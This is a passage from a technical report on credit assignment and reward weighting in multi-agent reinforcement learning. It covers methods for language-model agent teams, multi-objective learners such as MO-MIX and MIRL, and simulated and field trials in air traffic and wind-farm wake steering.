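So *m* is the fraction by which the reward discounts an agent's effect on others. When station 5 cut its output, it gained 4 and the tenth station lost 7. With *m* = 0.5, station 5 receives 4 − 3.5 = +0.5 and learns to cut output, although the team loses 3. The reward discourages this cut only if *m* is below 3/7, or about 0.43.

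Some designers use the team's average instead of its sum, which discounts other agents' results much more steeply. With ten agents and *m* = 0.5, an agent's own result has a weight of 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, and each other agent's result has a weight of 0.05. This nominally even split therefore counts an agent's effect on itself 11 times as much as its effect on any other agent.

The mixing share can also change the balance between objectives. Suppose each station has a meter for its own fuel cost, but a single monitor measures emissions for the whole region. The local reward can then include only cost:

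L = −0.4 × own cost

G = −(0.4 × total cost + 0.6 × total emissions).

If a station's choices affect only its own cost and the region's emissions, cost keeps its weight of 0.4 because it appears in both parts of the mixture. Emissions appear only in G, so their weight falls to 0.6 × (1 − m). The next table applies this to the five schedules from the opening example.

| Local share *m* | Weight on cost | Weight on emissions | Same weights, scaled to add up to 1 | Best schedule under these weights |
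|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40, 0.60 | Middle |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.57, 0.43 | Middle |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.73, 0.27 | Cheap |

Once *m* exceeds two thirds, the team's preferred schedule switches from Middle to Cheap. The designer may have raised *m* only to speed up learning, but doing so has the same effect as raising the weight on cost from 0.4 to 0.73. No other schedule dominates Cheap, so a check for waste would not detect the problem.

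How much this matters depends on whether the two parts measure the same thing. In Pistonball, both measure the ball's movement, so the share mainly affects how clearly each piston's reward reflects its own contribution. In Flatland, the local part measures each train's delay and the team part measures whether everyone arrives. With both weights at 1, a train that waits two steps to let another through loses 2 points and gains at most 1 from the shared bonus, so it has no reason to wait unless waiting also helps the train itself.

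Even the dependence-graph method mixes in a little of the rewards of agents that seem unconnected, because the learned graph may miss some arrows. At Le and Ta's settings, those rewards still count for 5%.

### Teams of language-model agents

Developers now also train teams of language models, in which one model might plan a task while others search for information or write code. The usual reward is a single score at the end, for example for a correct answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 69 papers, up to July 2026, on assigning credit in language-model training. A run with many steps can involve 100,000 to 500,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write.

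GRPO, a widely used training method, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each score with the group's average. If two of four attempts succeed, every token in the successful ones receives +0.5 and every token in the failures receives −0.5. In a team, this amounts to rewarding every agent with G, so a searcher that found nothing useful gets the same credit as the coder that solved the problem anyway.

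M-GRPO, one of the methods that Zhang describes, estimates each agent's contribution by comparing results across different team compositions, then compares each agent's own attempts with one another. Developers can then update the agents separately.

#### Leaving one agent out

Another method, C3, comes closer to a difference reward. It calculates

credit for agent *k* = actual score − estimated score with agent *k*'s part replaced by a default.

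C3 generally uses a language model to predict how the run would have gone with the replacement, rather than running the task again, so the credit is only as accurate as that prediction. Suppose a team succeeds and scores 1. If the model predicts a 90% chance of success without the searcher, the searcher's credit is 0.1. If real replays would have succeeded only 40% of the time, the credit should have been 0.6.

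For a replay to be reliable, according to Zhang, the experimenter has to restore the exact situation before the action, including hidden parts such as open files or the state of a website, then run the original action and a substitute under the same conditions. The average difference in score over many such pairs is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect compared with that particular substitute. Feeding the saved text back into the model isn't enough if the text leaves out something that affects the result.

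A text record alone may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. In a version of Zhang's example, an agent always picks database A for half of its tasks and database B for the other half, based on something the record doesn't show, and it always succeeds. A might have worked for every task and B only for those where the agent chose it, or the reverse. Both cases produce the same record, but choosing A instead of B raises the average chance of success by 50 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by the same amount in the second.

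#### Gains and costs

SHARP estimates Shapley shares by sampling groups of agents. Each agent's training signal is a weighted sum of the team's reward, the agent's estimated marginal contribution and a score for its tool use. Zhang reports that SHARP outperformed single agents by 23.7% and other multi-agent methods by 14.1% on average. The weights can shift the team's priorities, just as the mixing share *m* can. Too much weight on tool use, for instance, could reward tidy tool calls that don't help solve the task.

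Dr. MAS scales each agent's results using that agent's own average and spread, because agents with different roles can have very different ranges of scores and a common average makes training unstable. This change improved average accuracy on mathematics tasks by 5.6%. Separate scaling distorted the balance between objectives in the beach game, but with a single score it changes only the size of an agent's updates, not the ranking of its actions.

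Zhang cautions against comparing such gains across papers, since they come from different models, tasks and budgets. Only nine of the 27 papers on agents or teams whose reporting Zhang checked in detail included repeated training runs, and a gain of a few percent from a single run could easily be luck.

Better credit can take considerable computation and time. If a team of five uses 200,000 tokens per run, replaying the task without each agent in turn adds a million tokens, and exact Shapley shares would take far more. Restarting from the middle of a run would use fewer, but Zhang notes that restoring a test environment can take seconds to minutes. C3's predictions avoid the replays but give less reliable credit.

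It is unclear whether these methods sacrificed speed or used more tokens to gain accuracy. Zhang's descriptions of M-GRPO, C3, SHARP and Dr. MAS include no token counts or training times, and none of the rewards in those descriptions penalizes token use. The nearest figure comes from CARL, a method for single agents that updates the model only at uncertain decisions. It matched ordinary training with 72% fewer updates, but Zhang points out that this doesn't mean 72% fewer runs of the task.

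## Learned credit with several objectives

COMA, VDN and QMIX learn from a single team score, so the designer has to fix the weights on cost and emissions before training. Priorities may change after training, as *Pareto-Guided Exploration for Multi-Objective Multiagent Learning* (Dixit and Tumer, 2026) points out, and the team then has to train again with new weights. Some newer methods therefore estimate how much each agent contributes to each objective and apply the weights afterwards, which also lets the designer give agents different weights.

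### One network for many weightings

*MO-MIX* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, first published in 2023, that extends QMIX to several objectives. Each agent's network receives the team's weights as input, along with the agent's observation and previous action. Observations contain far more numbers than the two weights, so the network could ignore the weights. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues copy the weights until they fill 14 inputs.

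For every action, the network outputs one value per objective. The agent multiplies each value by its objective's weight, adds the results and picks the action with the highest total. During training, a mixing network combines the agents' values into team values, separately for each objective. As in QMIX, raising an agent's value on an objective cannot lower the team's value on it. The training program draws new objective weights for each episode, so a single network learns to handle all of them.

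Hu and colleagues state that the agents' separate choices also give the team its highest weighted value. QMIX guarantees this for one objective but not for two, because each track can scale an agent's values differently. Suppose the weights are 0.4 on cost and 0.6 on emissions, and higher values are better. Station 5 values one action at 5 on cost and 0 on emissions, and another at 0 on cost and 3 on emissions. The weighted totals are 2.0 and 1.8, so the station picks the first action.

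If the cost track multiplies the station's values by 1 and the emissions track multiplies them by 2, the first action adds 2.0 to the team's weighted value and the second adds 3.6. The station has picked the wrong action because it gives emissions half the importance that the team does. Training may keep the two multipliers similar, but the design doesn't require it. Adding the agents' values on each track, as VDN does, would avoid the problem.

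In the main test, three agents had to stay close to three landmarks while keeping away from one another. Hu and colleagues compared MO-MIX with a baseline that trained QMIX from scratch for each of 41 weightings of the objectives. MO-MIX reached a hypervolume of 11,081, compared with 9,448 for the baseline, and needed 75,000 training episodes instead of about a million. In a StarCraft battle where the objectives were to inflict damage and to avoid it, MO-MIX reached a hypervolume of 7,372 and the baseline reached 6,227.

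### Separate credit for each objective

The counterfactual in COMA extends to several objectives more simply. The critic estimates a separate team value for each objective *k*, and agent *i*'s credit on that objective is

Aᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = Q⁽ᵏ⁾(o, a) − Σ πᵢ(b) × Q⁽ᵏ⁾(o, others, b),

where *o* stands for all the agents' observations and *a* for their joint action. As before, the sum runs over the actions *b* that agent *i* could have taken. Xia and Herrmann build their method on this formula. When there are too many actions to list, they draw eight from the agent's policy and average over those.

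In the next example, a station cuts its output a quarter of the time and otherwise holds it steady. The team values are negative because they measure cost and emissions. Their averages are −44 for cost and −36 for emissions.

| Action | Team value (cost, emissions) | Credit (cost, emissions) | Credit with weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Credit with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut output | −50, −30 | −6, +6 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
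| Hold output | −42, −38 | +2, −2 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The same pair of credits works for any weights. An operator who cares more about emissions wants the station to cut its output, while one who cares more about cost wants it to keep its output steady.

If every agent uses the team's weights and both critics are accurate, the weighted credit equals the credit COMA would calculate from the weighted team score, so keeping the objectives separate doesn't change what the agents learn. It makes a difference when the separate objectives are easier for the critic to predict than the weighted score, or when agents use different weights.

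### Agents that learn their own weights

Xia and Herrmann's full method, MIRL, keeps the team's weights *w* fixed but lets each agent *i* learn its own weights ωᵢ. The agents share one policy network, which can take an input identifying the agent. Training repeats two steps.

In the first step, the team acts, the program calculates every agent's credits, and each agent's *own* weights turn its credits into one number. The settings θ of the policy network then become

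θ′ = θ + α × average of [∇log π(aᵢ) × (ωᵢ · Aᵢ)],

where α is the learning rate and the average covers all agents and time steps. This makes actions with positive weighted credit more likely.

In the second step, the updated team acts again. The program calculates new credits A′ and combines them with the *team's* weights:

J(θ′) = average of [log π(a′ᵢ) × (w · A′ᵢ)].

It then asks how J would have changed if agent *i* had used slightly different weights in the first step, and adjusts ωᵢ in the direction that raises J. When the two objectives are a task and saving energy, the push on the agent's task weight is proportional to

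p(1 − p) × (h · g_task − h · g_energy).

Here *p* is the agent's current task weight, *h* is the change to the network that would raise J fastest, and the two *g* terms are the changes that the agent's task credit and energy credit would each have produced alone. If learning from the task credit would have helped the team more than learning from the energy credit, the agent's task weight rises and its energy weight falls.

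The method has two versions. In the static version, each agent's weights start close to the team's and change only during training. In the dynamic version, a small extra network sets each agent's weights at every time step based on what the agent has observed, so they can also change within an episode.

#### Keeping individual weights in check

An agent with its own weights no longer has a reward aligned with the team's weighted score. In the table above, cutting output scores higher under the team's weights, but a station with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would learn to hold it.

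The second step should eventually correct this. Once an agent's policy has converged under its own weights, its task and energy credits push the policy in opposite directions. If the agent's task weight is above the team's, the team would gain from a move towards saving energy, so the second step lowers the task weight. This argument is exact only if each agent has its own policy network. Xia and Herrmann's agents share one, so an agent's weights could differ from the team's for longer.

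Credit size also matters early in training, because an objective with larger credits changes the network more and can gain weight simply by moving the policy further in a useful direction.

### How different weights can serve one team goal

An agent that follows the team's weights already learns in the direction that improves the team's score fastest. Giving agents different weights can still help by leading similar agents to take different roles. Suppose two robots can each go to a landmark or stay put. The team earns 10 on the task if at least one goes, and each robot that goes uses 6 units of energy. If task reward and energy use each have a weight of 0.5, the team scores 2 if one robot goes, −1 if both go and 0 if neither does.

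If the robots behave identically, their best average score is 0.8, which they get by each going 40% of the time. Suppose instead that robot 1 puts 0.7 of its weight on the task and robot 2 puts 0.3. Robot 2 never gains by going, because it would get 3 − 4.2 = −1.2 even if robot 1 stayed. With robot 2 staying, robot 1 gains 7 − 1.8 = 5.2 by going, so exactly one robot goes and the team gets its best score of 2.

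The robots can then return to equal weights without changing their behaviour, because robot 1 gains 2 by going and robot 2 would lose 3 by joining it. They needed different weights only to reach this arrangement. Robots that learn separately with equal weights might also find it by chance.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example with two self-driving cars at a junction without signals. If both put speed first, they may collide, and if both put safety first, they may both wait. Wang and colleagues also prove a condition under which different weights help. Let bᵢ be a list of numbers, one per objective, that measures how much the team gains when agent *i* learns to do better on that objective. For a small learning step, the part of the team's gain that depends on the agents' weights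 pᵢ is proportional to

Σ pᵢ · bᵢ = N × (average p · average b) + Σ (pᵢ − average p) · (bᵢ − average b).

The last term is positive when agents put extra weight on the objectives where they are especially useful to the team. For example, suppose b₁ is (2, 0) and b₂ is (0, 2). The sum is 2 if both agents use equal weights, 4 if each puts all its weight on the objective where it is useful, and 0 if each puts all its weight on the other one. The theorem assumes that the agents' weights match their strengths, so it doesn't show that learning will produce such weights.

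Their experiments suggest that it can. In one task, two agents had to cover two landmarks, and each objective was the distance to one landmark. The agents learned to prefer different landmarks and always succeeded, while MAPPO with equal weights succeeded 80% of the time. A small training bonus for using different weights sped up early learning, but a large one slowed it down.

The team's goal in this work is a single score, such as task success, and the objectives serve only as guidance. The results therefore support using different weights to coordinate the team, but they don't show whether it achieves the balance a designer asked for.

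### Four tasks with an energy cost

Xia and Herrmann tested MIRL on four tasks in which simulated agents move around a flat surface for 25 time steps. In Spread, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. In Formation, three agents must space themselves evenly around a circle, and in Line they must do so along a line between two landmarks. In Reference, two agents each have a target that only the other knows, so they must communicate.

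The second objective in every task was to use little energy. An agent's energy use is the square of how hard it pushes, and messages in Reference also use energy. The exchange rate between energy and the first objective depends on the task. With equal weights, a full push by every agent along one axis for one step counts as much as 2 units of total distance from the landmarks in Spread and 3 units of total distance from the ideal positions in Formation.

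For most methods, Xia and Herrmann trained a separate team for each of 21 weightings, ranging from all the weight on the task to all the weight on energy. They divided five million time steps among these teams and repeated the whole process three times. The table gives the average hypervolume and the standard deviation between runs. "Shared critic" is the better of two PPO methods whose critic sees all the agents' observations during training.

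| Method | Spread | Formation | Line | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 1,223 ± 15 | 1,360 ± 10 | 1,245 ± 70 | 1,844 ± 24 |
| MO-MIX | 1,213 ± 131 | 1,526 ± 334 | 1,239 ± 433 | 2,016 ± 70 |
| Shared critic | 1,512 ± 19 | 1,975 ± 40 | 1,697 ± 14 | 2,413 ± 37 |
| Objective-wise credit | 1,570 ± 9 | 2,179 ± 23 | 1,959 ± 26 | 2,567 ± 22 |
| MIRL, static weights | 1,581 ± 30 | 2,187 ± 8 | 1,957 ± 22 | 2,587 ± 28 |
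| MIRL, dynamic weights | 1,595 ± 20 | 2,196 ± 16 | 1,966 ± 24 | 2,587 ± 28 |

#### Where the gain comes from

The next table splits the improvement of the dynamic version of MIRL over the shared critic into two parts. The last column is the standard error of the gain from learned weights, calculated from the reported standard deviations.

| Task | Gain from objective-wise credit | Further gain from learned weights | Standard error of the further gain |
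|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 58 | 24 | 13 |
| Formation | 203 | 17 | 16 |
| Line | 261 | 7 | 21 |
| Reference | 154 | 20 | 20 |

Objective-wise credit accounts for 70% of the improvement on the Spread task and 88% to 97% on the other tasks. These gains are about 5 to 15 times their standard errors, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The gains from learned weights are much less certain. They are only 0.4% to 1.6% of the hypervolume, and even the gain in Spread is less than twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with three runs per method. All four gains are positive, but that would happen one time in 16 even if the learned weights had no effect. Xia and Herrmann suggest that learned weights help most in Spread because the agents there must keep adjusting to one another. The results are consistent with that explanation but too noisy to confirm it.

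The larger gain may not come from keeping the objectives separate either, because the methods with objective-wise credit also used a counterfactual, a policy network with memory and a higher learning rate than the PPO methods. Ordinary COMA trained on the weighted score would in theory give the same credit, but the experiment didn't include it. The gain could therefore come entirely from better credit or from the other differences.

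MO-MIX was at a disadvantage in this test. It can only choose from a fixed list of actions, so Xia and Herrmann let it either stay still or move in one of four directions. The other methods could use weaker pushes. Two pushes at half strength use half the energy of one full push, so if MO-MIX's moves were all at full strength, they wasted energy. MO-MIX also had to learn every weighting with one network.

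### Did the teams deliver the requested balance?

Hypervolume ignores the requested weights, and expected utility assumes that someone picks the best policy for each weighting. Xia and Herrmann also remove dominated policies before calculating the measures. A team that was asked to save energy but concentrated on the task could therefore raise the expected utility for other weights, and a wasteful team would be left out of the results.

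Sparsity is even less informative. In Spread, MO-MIX had the best sparsity, 0.07, but the worst hypervolume. Its sparsity may be best partly because Xia and Herrmann evaluated it at 81 weightings and the other methods at 21, which leaves smaller gaps between its solutions.

These measures do suit a designer who looks through a set of outcomes and picks one. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of a seriously ill patient choosing a treatment. The patient may be unable to say exactly how much a better chance of a cure is worth in side effects, but can choose from a list of options. A designer who sets the weights and trusts the team to follow them needs a different test, such as the average over all requested weights *w* of

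(highest weighted value of any policy in the set) − (weighted value of the policy trained for *w*).

Expected utility measures only the first term. Xia and Herrmann could calculate the second without further training, because they trained a team for every weighting. Their appendix instead plots the agents' own weights. In Line, these weights start close to the team's and then separate. In Spread, with a team weight of 0.35 on the task, the dynamic version's weights move further from their starting point than the static version's. The plots show that the agents learned different weights, but not whether the team as a whole still followed the 0.35 weighting.

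However, when Hu and colleagues trained QMIX separately for 41 weightings, they got only 17 distinct, non-dominated outcomes, and with 101 weightings they got 21. Some repetition is legitimate because neighbouring weightings can have the same best outcome, but they also report that some outcomes were dominated. They acknowledge that training with fixed weights doesn't guarantee a policy that matches those weights. For example, a walking robot can easily save energy by standing still, but learning to walk fast on little energy takes much longer, so training may settle on an easier but worse compromise.

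Hu and colleagues also come closer to the right test than Xia and Herrmann do. They plot MO-MIX's average reward during training, weighted by the weights the team was given. This average rises steadily, which suggests that the team learned to perform better under those weights. They don't compare it with the baseline or the best possible value, so the plot doesn't show how far the team still was from the requested balance.

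#### What the benchmarks test

The two main benchmark collections don't fill this gap. In MOMAland, Felten and colleagues trained teams of walking robots to carry a package quickly while keeping it steady. They used 20 evenly spaced weightings and scored the results by hypervolume, expected utility and the number of non-dominated policies. In the run they plotted, only four policies were non-dominated.

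MOMAland compares the weights on drivers' objectives in a traffic game with the results. The drivers who cared only about time got the opposite of what their weights were meant to produce. But they learned from their own journeys and tolls, so the result is little evidence about teams that share a reward.

Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2024) presented MOSMAC, a benchmark based on StarCraft in which teams must fight enemies and reach a series of targets. A weight α sets the balance between the two objectives. Geng and colleagues tested nine learning methods and found that independent learners did better than those with centralised training, the opposite of Xia and Herrmann's result. They compared the methods on short and long tasks, but their findings don't cover how the balance between fighting and moving changes with α.

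### When agents serve different people

So far, one set of weights has defined success for the whole team, even when the agents learned with different weights. Rădulescu and colleagues classify problems by whether the agents share a reward and by whose preferences count. A team with a shared reward and one set of preferences has a best joint policy to aim for. If each agent serves a person with different preferences, there may be no outcome that everyone considers best, and researchers usually look for an equilibrium instead. A third possibility is *social choice*, in which an outside rule combines everyone's preferences, for example by adding them up.

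A shared reward doesn't prevent conflict between agents with different preferences. Suppose two power stations both receive the team's scores for cost and emissions. Station 1 serves a finance department that puts 0.9 of the weight on cost, and station 2 serves an environmental department that puts 0.9 on emissions. Station 1 can switch to a cheaper fuel, which improves the cost score by 1 and worsens the emissions score by 3. Station 2 can run a filter, which improves the emissions score by 1 and worsens the cost score by 3.

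Each station gains 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 from its own change, whatever the other does. When both act, both scores fall by 2, so the departments get a dominated outcome. With equal weights, each change would be worth −1 and neither station would make it. Mannion and Rădulescu, cited by Felten and colleagues, showed that some games of this kind have no equilibrium on the Pareto front.

The same could happen in a team whose agents learn their own weights. In this example, a station makes the harmful change once it puts more than 0.75 of its weight on its favoured objective. Weights that differ between agents can therefore cause waste as well as prevent it, and MIRL relies on its second step to keep the weights within safe limits.

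With individual rewards, people can also miss an outcome that would be better overall. In an example from Rădulescu and colleagues, two commuters choose between a taxi, which costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, and a train, which costs 5 and takes 30 minutes. If both choose the taxi, they split the fare. Suppose the first commuter gives cost a weight of 0.7 and the second gives it 0.85. The table shows their weighted totals, where lower is better.

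| Choice | First commuter | Second commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taxi | 10 | 10 |
| Taxi alone | 17 | 18.5 |
| Train | 12.5 | 8.75 |

The second commuter always prefers the train, so the first takes it too rather than pay for a taxi alone. In this equilibrium, their totals add up to 21.25, compared with 20 for the shared taxi, which a social-choice rule that minimises the sum would select. If the first commuter paid 2 of the second's fare, the totals for the shared taxi would be 11.4 and 8.3, and both would prefer it.

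Such a payment is possible only if someone knows roughly what both commuters want. *Achieving Equilibrium Under Utility Heterogeneity*, by Li, Luo and colleagues, presents a method meant to reach equilibrium among agents with different preferences. However, Felten and colleagues note that an equilibrium may not exist when preferences are non-linear and apply to average results.

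## Tests on recorded air traffic and working wind farms

The experiments so far took place in games, benchmarks and simplified simulations. The evidence closest to practice comes from air traffic and wind power, but it is limited. The air-traffic studies compared the team score G with the difference reward D only in a simulator. The wind-farm trials used working turbines, but they compared individual with collective control and did not train agents with difference rewards.

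### Spacing aircraft on their way to crowded airspace

*Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (Tumer and Agogino, 2007) used FACET, a NASA simulator that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also uses. FACET moves aircraft along their flight plans and counts the aircraft in each *sector*, a block of airspace with an official capacity.

Tumer and Agogino assigned agents to *fixes*, the points on the map that flight plans pass through. If every aircraft were an agent, there would be more than 40,000 agents a day, and each would have little chance to learn. The agent at each fix chooses how many miles apart approaching aircraft must stay. A wider gap reduces crowding further along the route but delays the aircraft behind.

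The team score is

G = −((1 − α) × delay + α × congestion),

where α is the designer's weight on congestion. The delay term counts the aircraft still in a sector after a cut-off time, and each one counts for more the later it is. The congestion term applies whenever a sector is full, and equals 50 × e^(0.3 × excess), where the excess is the number of aircraft over capacity.

Because of the exponential, removing one aircraft from a sector reduces congestion by 24 units if the sector is two over capacity, but by 260 if it is ten over. With the same α, a team should therefore accept much more delay to relieve a badly overcrowded sector than a slightly overcrowded one.

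#### Estimating the counterfactual from averages

Computing D exactly takes one extra FACET run per agent, so with 20 agents every learning step takes 21 runs. Nearly all of this time goes to the aircraft counts, because FACET takes seconds to produce them, while computing the penalties from the counts takes microseconds.

Tumer and Agogino therefore estimated only the counts. Each agent keeps a table of the average counts it has seen with each spacing, and uses it to calculate

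counterfactual count = actual count − average with the chosen spacing + average with the default.

Suppose a sector has room for 20 aircraft and now holds 24. On average, it has held 23 when an agent used the spacing it just chose and 26 when the agent used its default. The estimated counterfactual, had the agent used its default this time, is 24 − 23 + 26 = 27 aircraft. The congestion penalty is 166 for 24 aircraft and 408 for 27, so the agent's choice reduced the penalty by about 242 units, before weighting.

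A variant replaces the default's average with the average over everything the agent has tried. It uses more data and resembles the aristocrat utility. Unlike the deep-learning methods that train a network to predict the whole reward, both versions keep the exact penalty formula, so the estimate can distort the designer's trade-off only through errors in the counts.

The estimate assumes that the agents' effects on the counts add up, which is roughly true if each aircraft passes through only one agent's fix. It also takes time to become accurate, and early in training, agents with estimated D did no better than agents with G.

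#### Results with equal weights

In the harder of two tests, 300 aircraft with artificial flight plans flew over four simulated hours, 200 heading for one crowded area and 100 for another. The table gives the average team score over 30 runs with 20 agents and α = 0.5. "Random search" tries random spacings and keeps the best, which Tumer and Agogino describe as a current industry approach.

| Method | Learning steps | FACET runs | Team score (closer to 0 is better) |
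|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2,100 | 2,100 | −639.0 |
| G | 2,100 | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Exact D | 100 | 2,100 | −277.0 |
| Estimated D, default spacing | 2,100 | 2,100 | −234.4 |
| Estimated D, average spacing | 2,100 | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Exact D | 2,100 | 44,100 | −219.9 |

With the same number of simulator runs, estimated D reduced the total penalty by 44% compared with G. Exact D did much better than G after only 100 learning steps, but it did worse than the estimates because each step used so many runs. After 21 times as much computation, exact D finished ahead of the estimates by less than one and a half standard errors, so the estimates may have been about as good.

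These scores are for the best policies the agents found, which may not be the ones they would have settled on. Tumer and Agogino also didn't test a local reward L, so the study can't show whether fixes rewarded only for their own traffic would have failed as badly as the power stations did.

#### Changing the weight on congestion

Tumer and Agogino then varied α from 0 to 1. With all the weight on congestion, every method settled on gaps so wide that no traffic got through. This brought the congestion penalty to zero but caused enormous delays. Even random search could find this solution, so the choice of reward hardly matters when only one objective counts.

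The methods differed most at intermediate weights, where G and random search did especially badly. Tumer and Agogino reason that if a team could minimise both delay and congestion at once, the best score would follow a straight line as α rose from 0 to 1. The D teams' scores were about as far from that line at α = 0.5 as at any other weight, which suggests that the objectives conflict there.

A poor weighted score in the middle of the range can come from waste or from a wrong balance, and the paper doesn't separate the two. The result still shows that D's advantage wasn't limited to one favorable setting. Teams with exact or estimated D also outperformed teams with G at α = 0.75 and with 50 agents.

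#### Aircraft that pass through several fixes

The averages are misleading when two agents affect the same aircraft. Suppose either of two fixes on one route could keep five aircraft out of a crowded sector alone, but both together keep out only six. When both are acting, each keeps out just one more aircraft than the other would alone, but a method that adds up separate effects would credit each with five.

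Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Regulating Air Traffic Flow with Coupled Agents*, grouped agents on the same route and recorded the counts for each combination of their actions. This grouping performed up to 20% better than ignoring the overlap. However, the tables of counts grow quickly, since three agents with five spacings each have 125 combinations.

They also let agents hold aircraft on the ground or send them along other routes. For rerouting, they replaced the lateness formula with a fixed penalty for aircraft missing from their usual sector. The weight α then balances congestion against this penalty instead of lateness, so α = 0.5 may not represent the same balance when agents reroute aircraft as when they delay them.

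The two researchers later added historical traffic from the Chicago and New York airspaces. Across the artificial and historical cases, agents with individual rewards reduced congestion by up to 80% compared with agents that received G. Recorded flights make the initial traffic realistic, but FACET still predicts how the aircraft would have moved under the agents' orders.

#### Congestion as a limit

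Safety rules may forbid a designer from trading congestion against delay. In *Addressing Hard Constraints in the Air Traffic Problem*, Curran, Agogino and Tumer use difference rewards and divide the agents into smaller sets so that the method can handle strict limits. *Distributed Coordination of Agents For Air Traffic Flow Management* describes a system in which a simple scheduler deals with congestion and the agents learn only to reduce delay. Because the agents then have one objective, the designer no longer needs α.

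In a 14-hour simulation of US airspace with more than 35,000 agents, that system performed 30% better than the scheduler alone. This figure measures the benefit of learning, not of using D instead of G.

### Turbines that slow the wind for others

A wind turbine leaves a *wake* of slower, more turbulent air behind it. Operators normally point every turbine straight into the wind, which lets each one produce as much power as it can by itself. In this report's terms, each turbine maximises a local reward, although its controller follows fixed rules and doesn't learn.

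With *wake steering*, an upstream turbine turns slightly away from the wind so that its wake passes beside the turbines behind it. Suppose the upstream turbine produces 100 units and the one behind it produces 40 when both face the wind. When the upstream turbine turns by 20 degrees, they produce 92 and 60. The turn lowers the upstream turbine's local reward by 8 and raises the team score by 12. The upstream turbine's difference reward, with "face the wind" as the default, is also +12.

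#### Ten days in Alberta

In *Wind farm power optimization through wake steering*, Howland, Lele and Dabiri (2019) tested this on six turbines in Alberta, Canada. The turbines stand in a row, and when the wind blows along it, the second produces 30% to 40% as much power as the first. They used a wake model to calculate the best angles from five years of operating data. For ten days in October 2018, the operator kept the first five turbines turned by 20 degrees whenever the wind came from the northwest.

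Compared with the previous five years, power rose by 7% to 13% at wind speeds near the site's average and by up to 47% in light winds. In one wind direction it fell by 13%, though the drop was not statistically significant. The hardware allowed only one set of angles for all northwesterly winds.

The evidence for these percentages is limited. The six combinations of wind speed and direction in the results contain 203 one-minute averages in total, or less than three and a half hours of operation. Howland and colleagues report that all five increases were statistically significant, but when they compared the trial with equally small samples from the earlier years, two of the five were no longer significant. The trial's ten days in one October may also have differed from the earlier years in ways that wind speed and direction don't capture.

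Northwesterly winds of this kind made up about 8% of the farm's night-time operation, so the gain over a whole year would be below 0.3%.

#### Switching back and forth

Later trials alternated between wake steering and ordinary control, which exposes both to similar weather. *Collective wind farm operation based on a predictive model*, which Howland published with a larger team in 2022, reports two experiments on three turbines at a farm in India. In the main experiment, from December 2020 to March 2021, the turbines switched control methods every two and a half hours, and a fourth turbine nearby served as a reference.

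The energy company RES has since tested its own product on a 21-turbine wind farm. According to RES's *Wake steering at scale*, the trial began in late 2025 and aimed for 1% more energy a year. The controller acted on 13 of the turbines, and RES switched it on and off every 50 minutes.

| Trial | Comparison | Gain in selected conditions | Gain over all winds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta, 6 turbines | 10 days against the previous five years | 7% to 13% near average wind speed | below 0.3% a year |
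| India, 3 turbines | alternating every 2.5 hours | 1.2% ± 0.4% in directions with wakes | 0.4% ± 0.3% |
| RES, 21 turbines | alternating every 50 minutes | up to 2.5% for some pairs | 0.6% (preliminary) |

The ranges for India are 95% confidence intervals. At moderate wind speeds of 6 to 8 metres per second, the gain in India was 3.0% for wind directions that produce wakes.

RES reported its figures for its own product, although it has released the data. Its poster shows that some turbines used a second method, called consensus control, either alone or with wake steering, so the gain for the whole farm may not come from wake steering alone.

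All three trials suggest that turbines can produce slightly more energy in total when some of them produce a little less. The trials don't show how to reward a learning agent for producing less, because models or purpose-built controllers set the turbines' angles.

#### Mechanical load

Turning a turbine away from the wind can put extra strain on its blades and other parts, so a farm that maximises energy may need more repairs. Limiting this strain is the main objective that competes with energy production, but the trials measured the strain poorly or not at all. Howland and colleagues did not measure fatigue in Alberta. *Field experiment for open-loop yaw-based wake steering*, which reports a trial on three-turbine rows in Italy, explicitly leaves out structural loads.

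The Indian trial did not measure loads directly either, but it recorded some of their causes. When the front turbine turned 20 degrees in the favourable direction in a northerly wind, turbulence at the two turbines behind it fell by 38% and 27%, which should reduce their wear. Over the main experiment, the front turbine's turning mechanism worked at 38% of the manufacturer's recommended maximum, compared with 29% under ordinary control. In simulations, the average effect on bending loads was between 0% and 5%.

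Collective control may therefore shift wear from some turbines to others as well as change the total. Agents would account for this shift only if the designer included it in the team score, as with fairness in the bar problem.

#### A learned controller in a wind tunnel

Su, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control*, put a substitute for load into the reward. They tested a learned controller on three model turbines in a wind tunnel, using wind directions recorded outdoors. The reward was

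total power − k × (sum of the angles by which the turbines face away from the wind),

where k is the designer's weight. A 20-degree turn is worthwhile only if it raises the farm's power by more than 20k.

The controller produced about 10% more power than turbines that each faced the wind. It performed about as well as a table of angles from a calibrated wake model, without needing such a model. One program set all three angles, so the experiment involved no credit assignment.

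The penalty treats left and right turns alike, but Howland and colleagues cite studies in which the direction of the turn determines whether fatigue rises or falls. A controller could therefore follow the weight k exactly and still strike the wrong balance between power and wear.

The training method also affects the balance. The program learned from a fixed set of past data. Su and colleagues penalised it for departing from the actions in that data, because its predictions for unfamiliar actions could be badly wrong. Another penalty discouraged abrupt changes. Both penalties are sensible, but they push the controller towards the trade-off that earlier controllers made, whatever value the designer gives k.

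### What simulators and field trials can measure

A simulator can replay the same four hours of traffic with one agent's spacing changed, as D requires, and can do so often enough for agents to learn. The best air-traffic result took 44,100 runs, equivalent to 20 years of continuous traffic.

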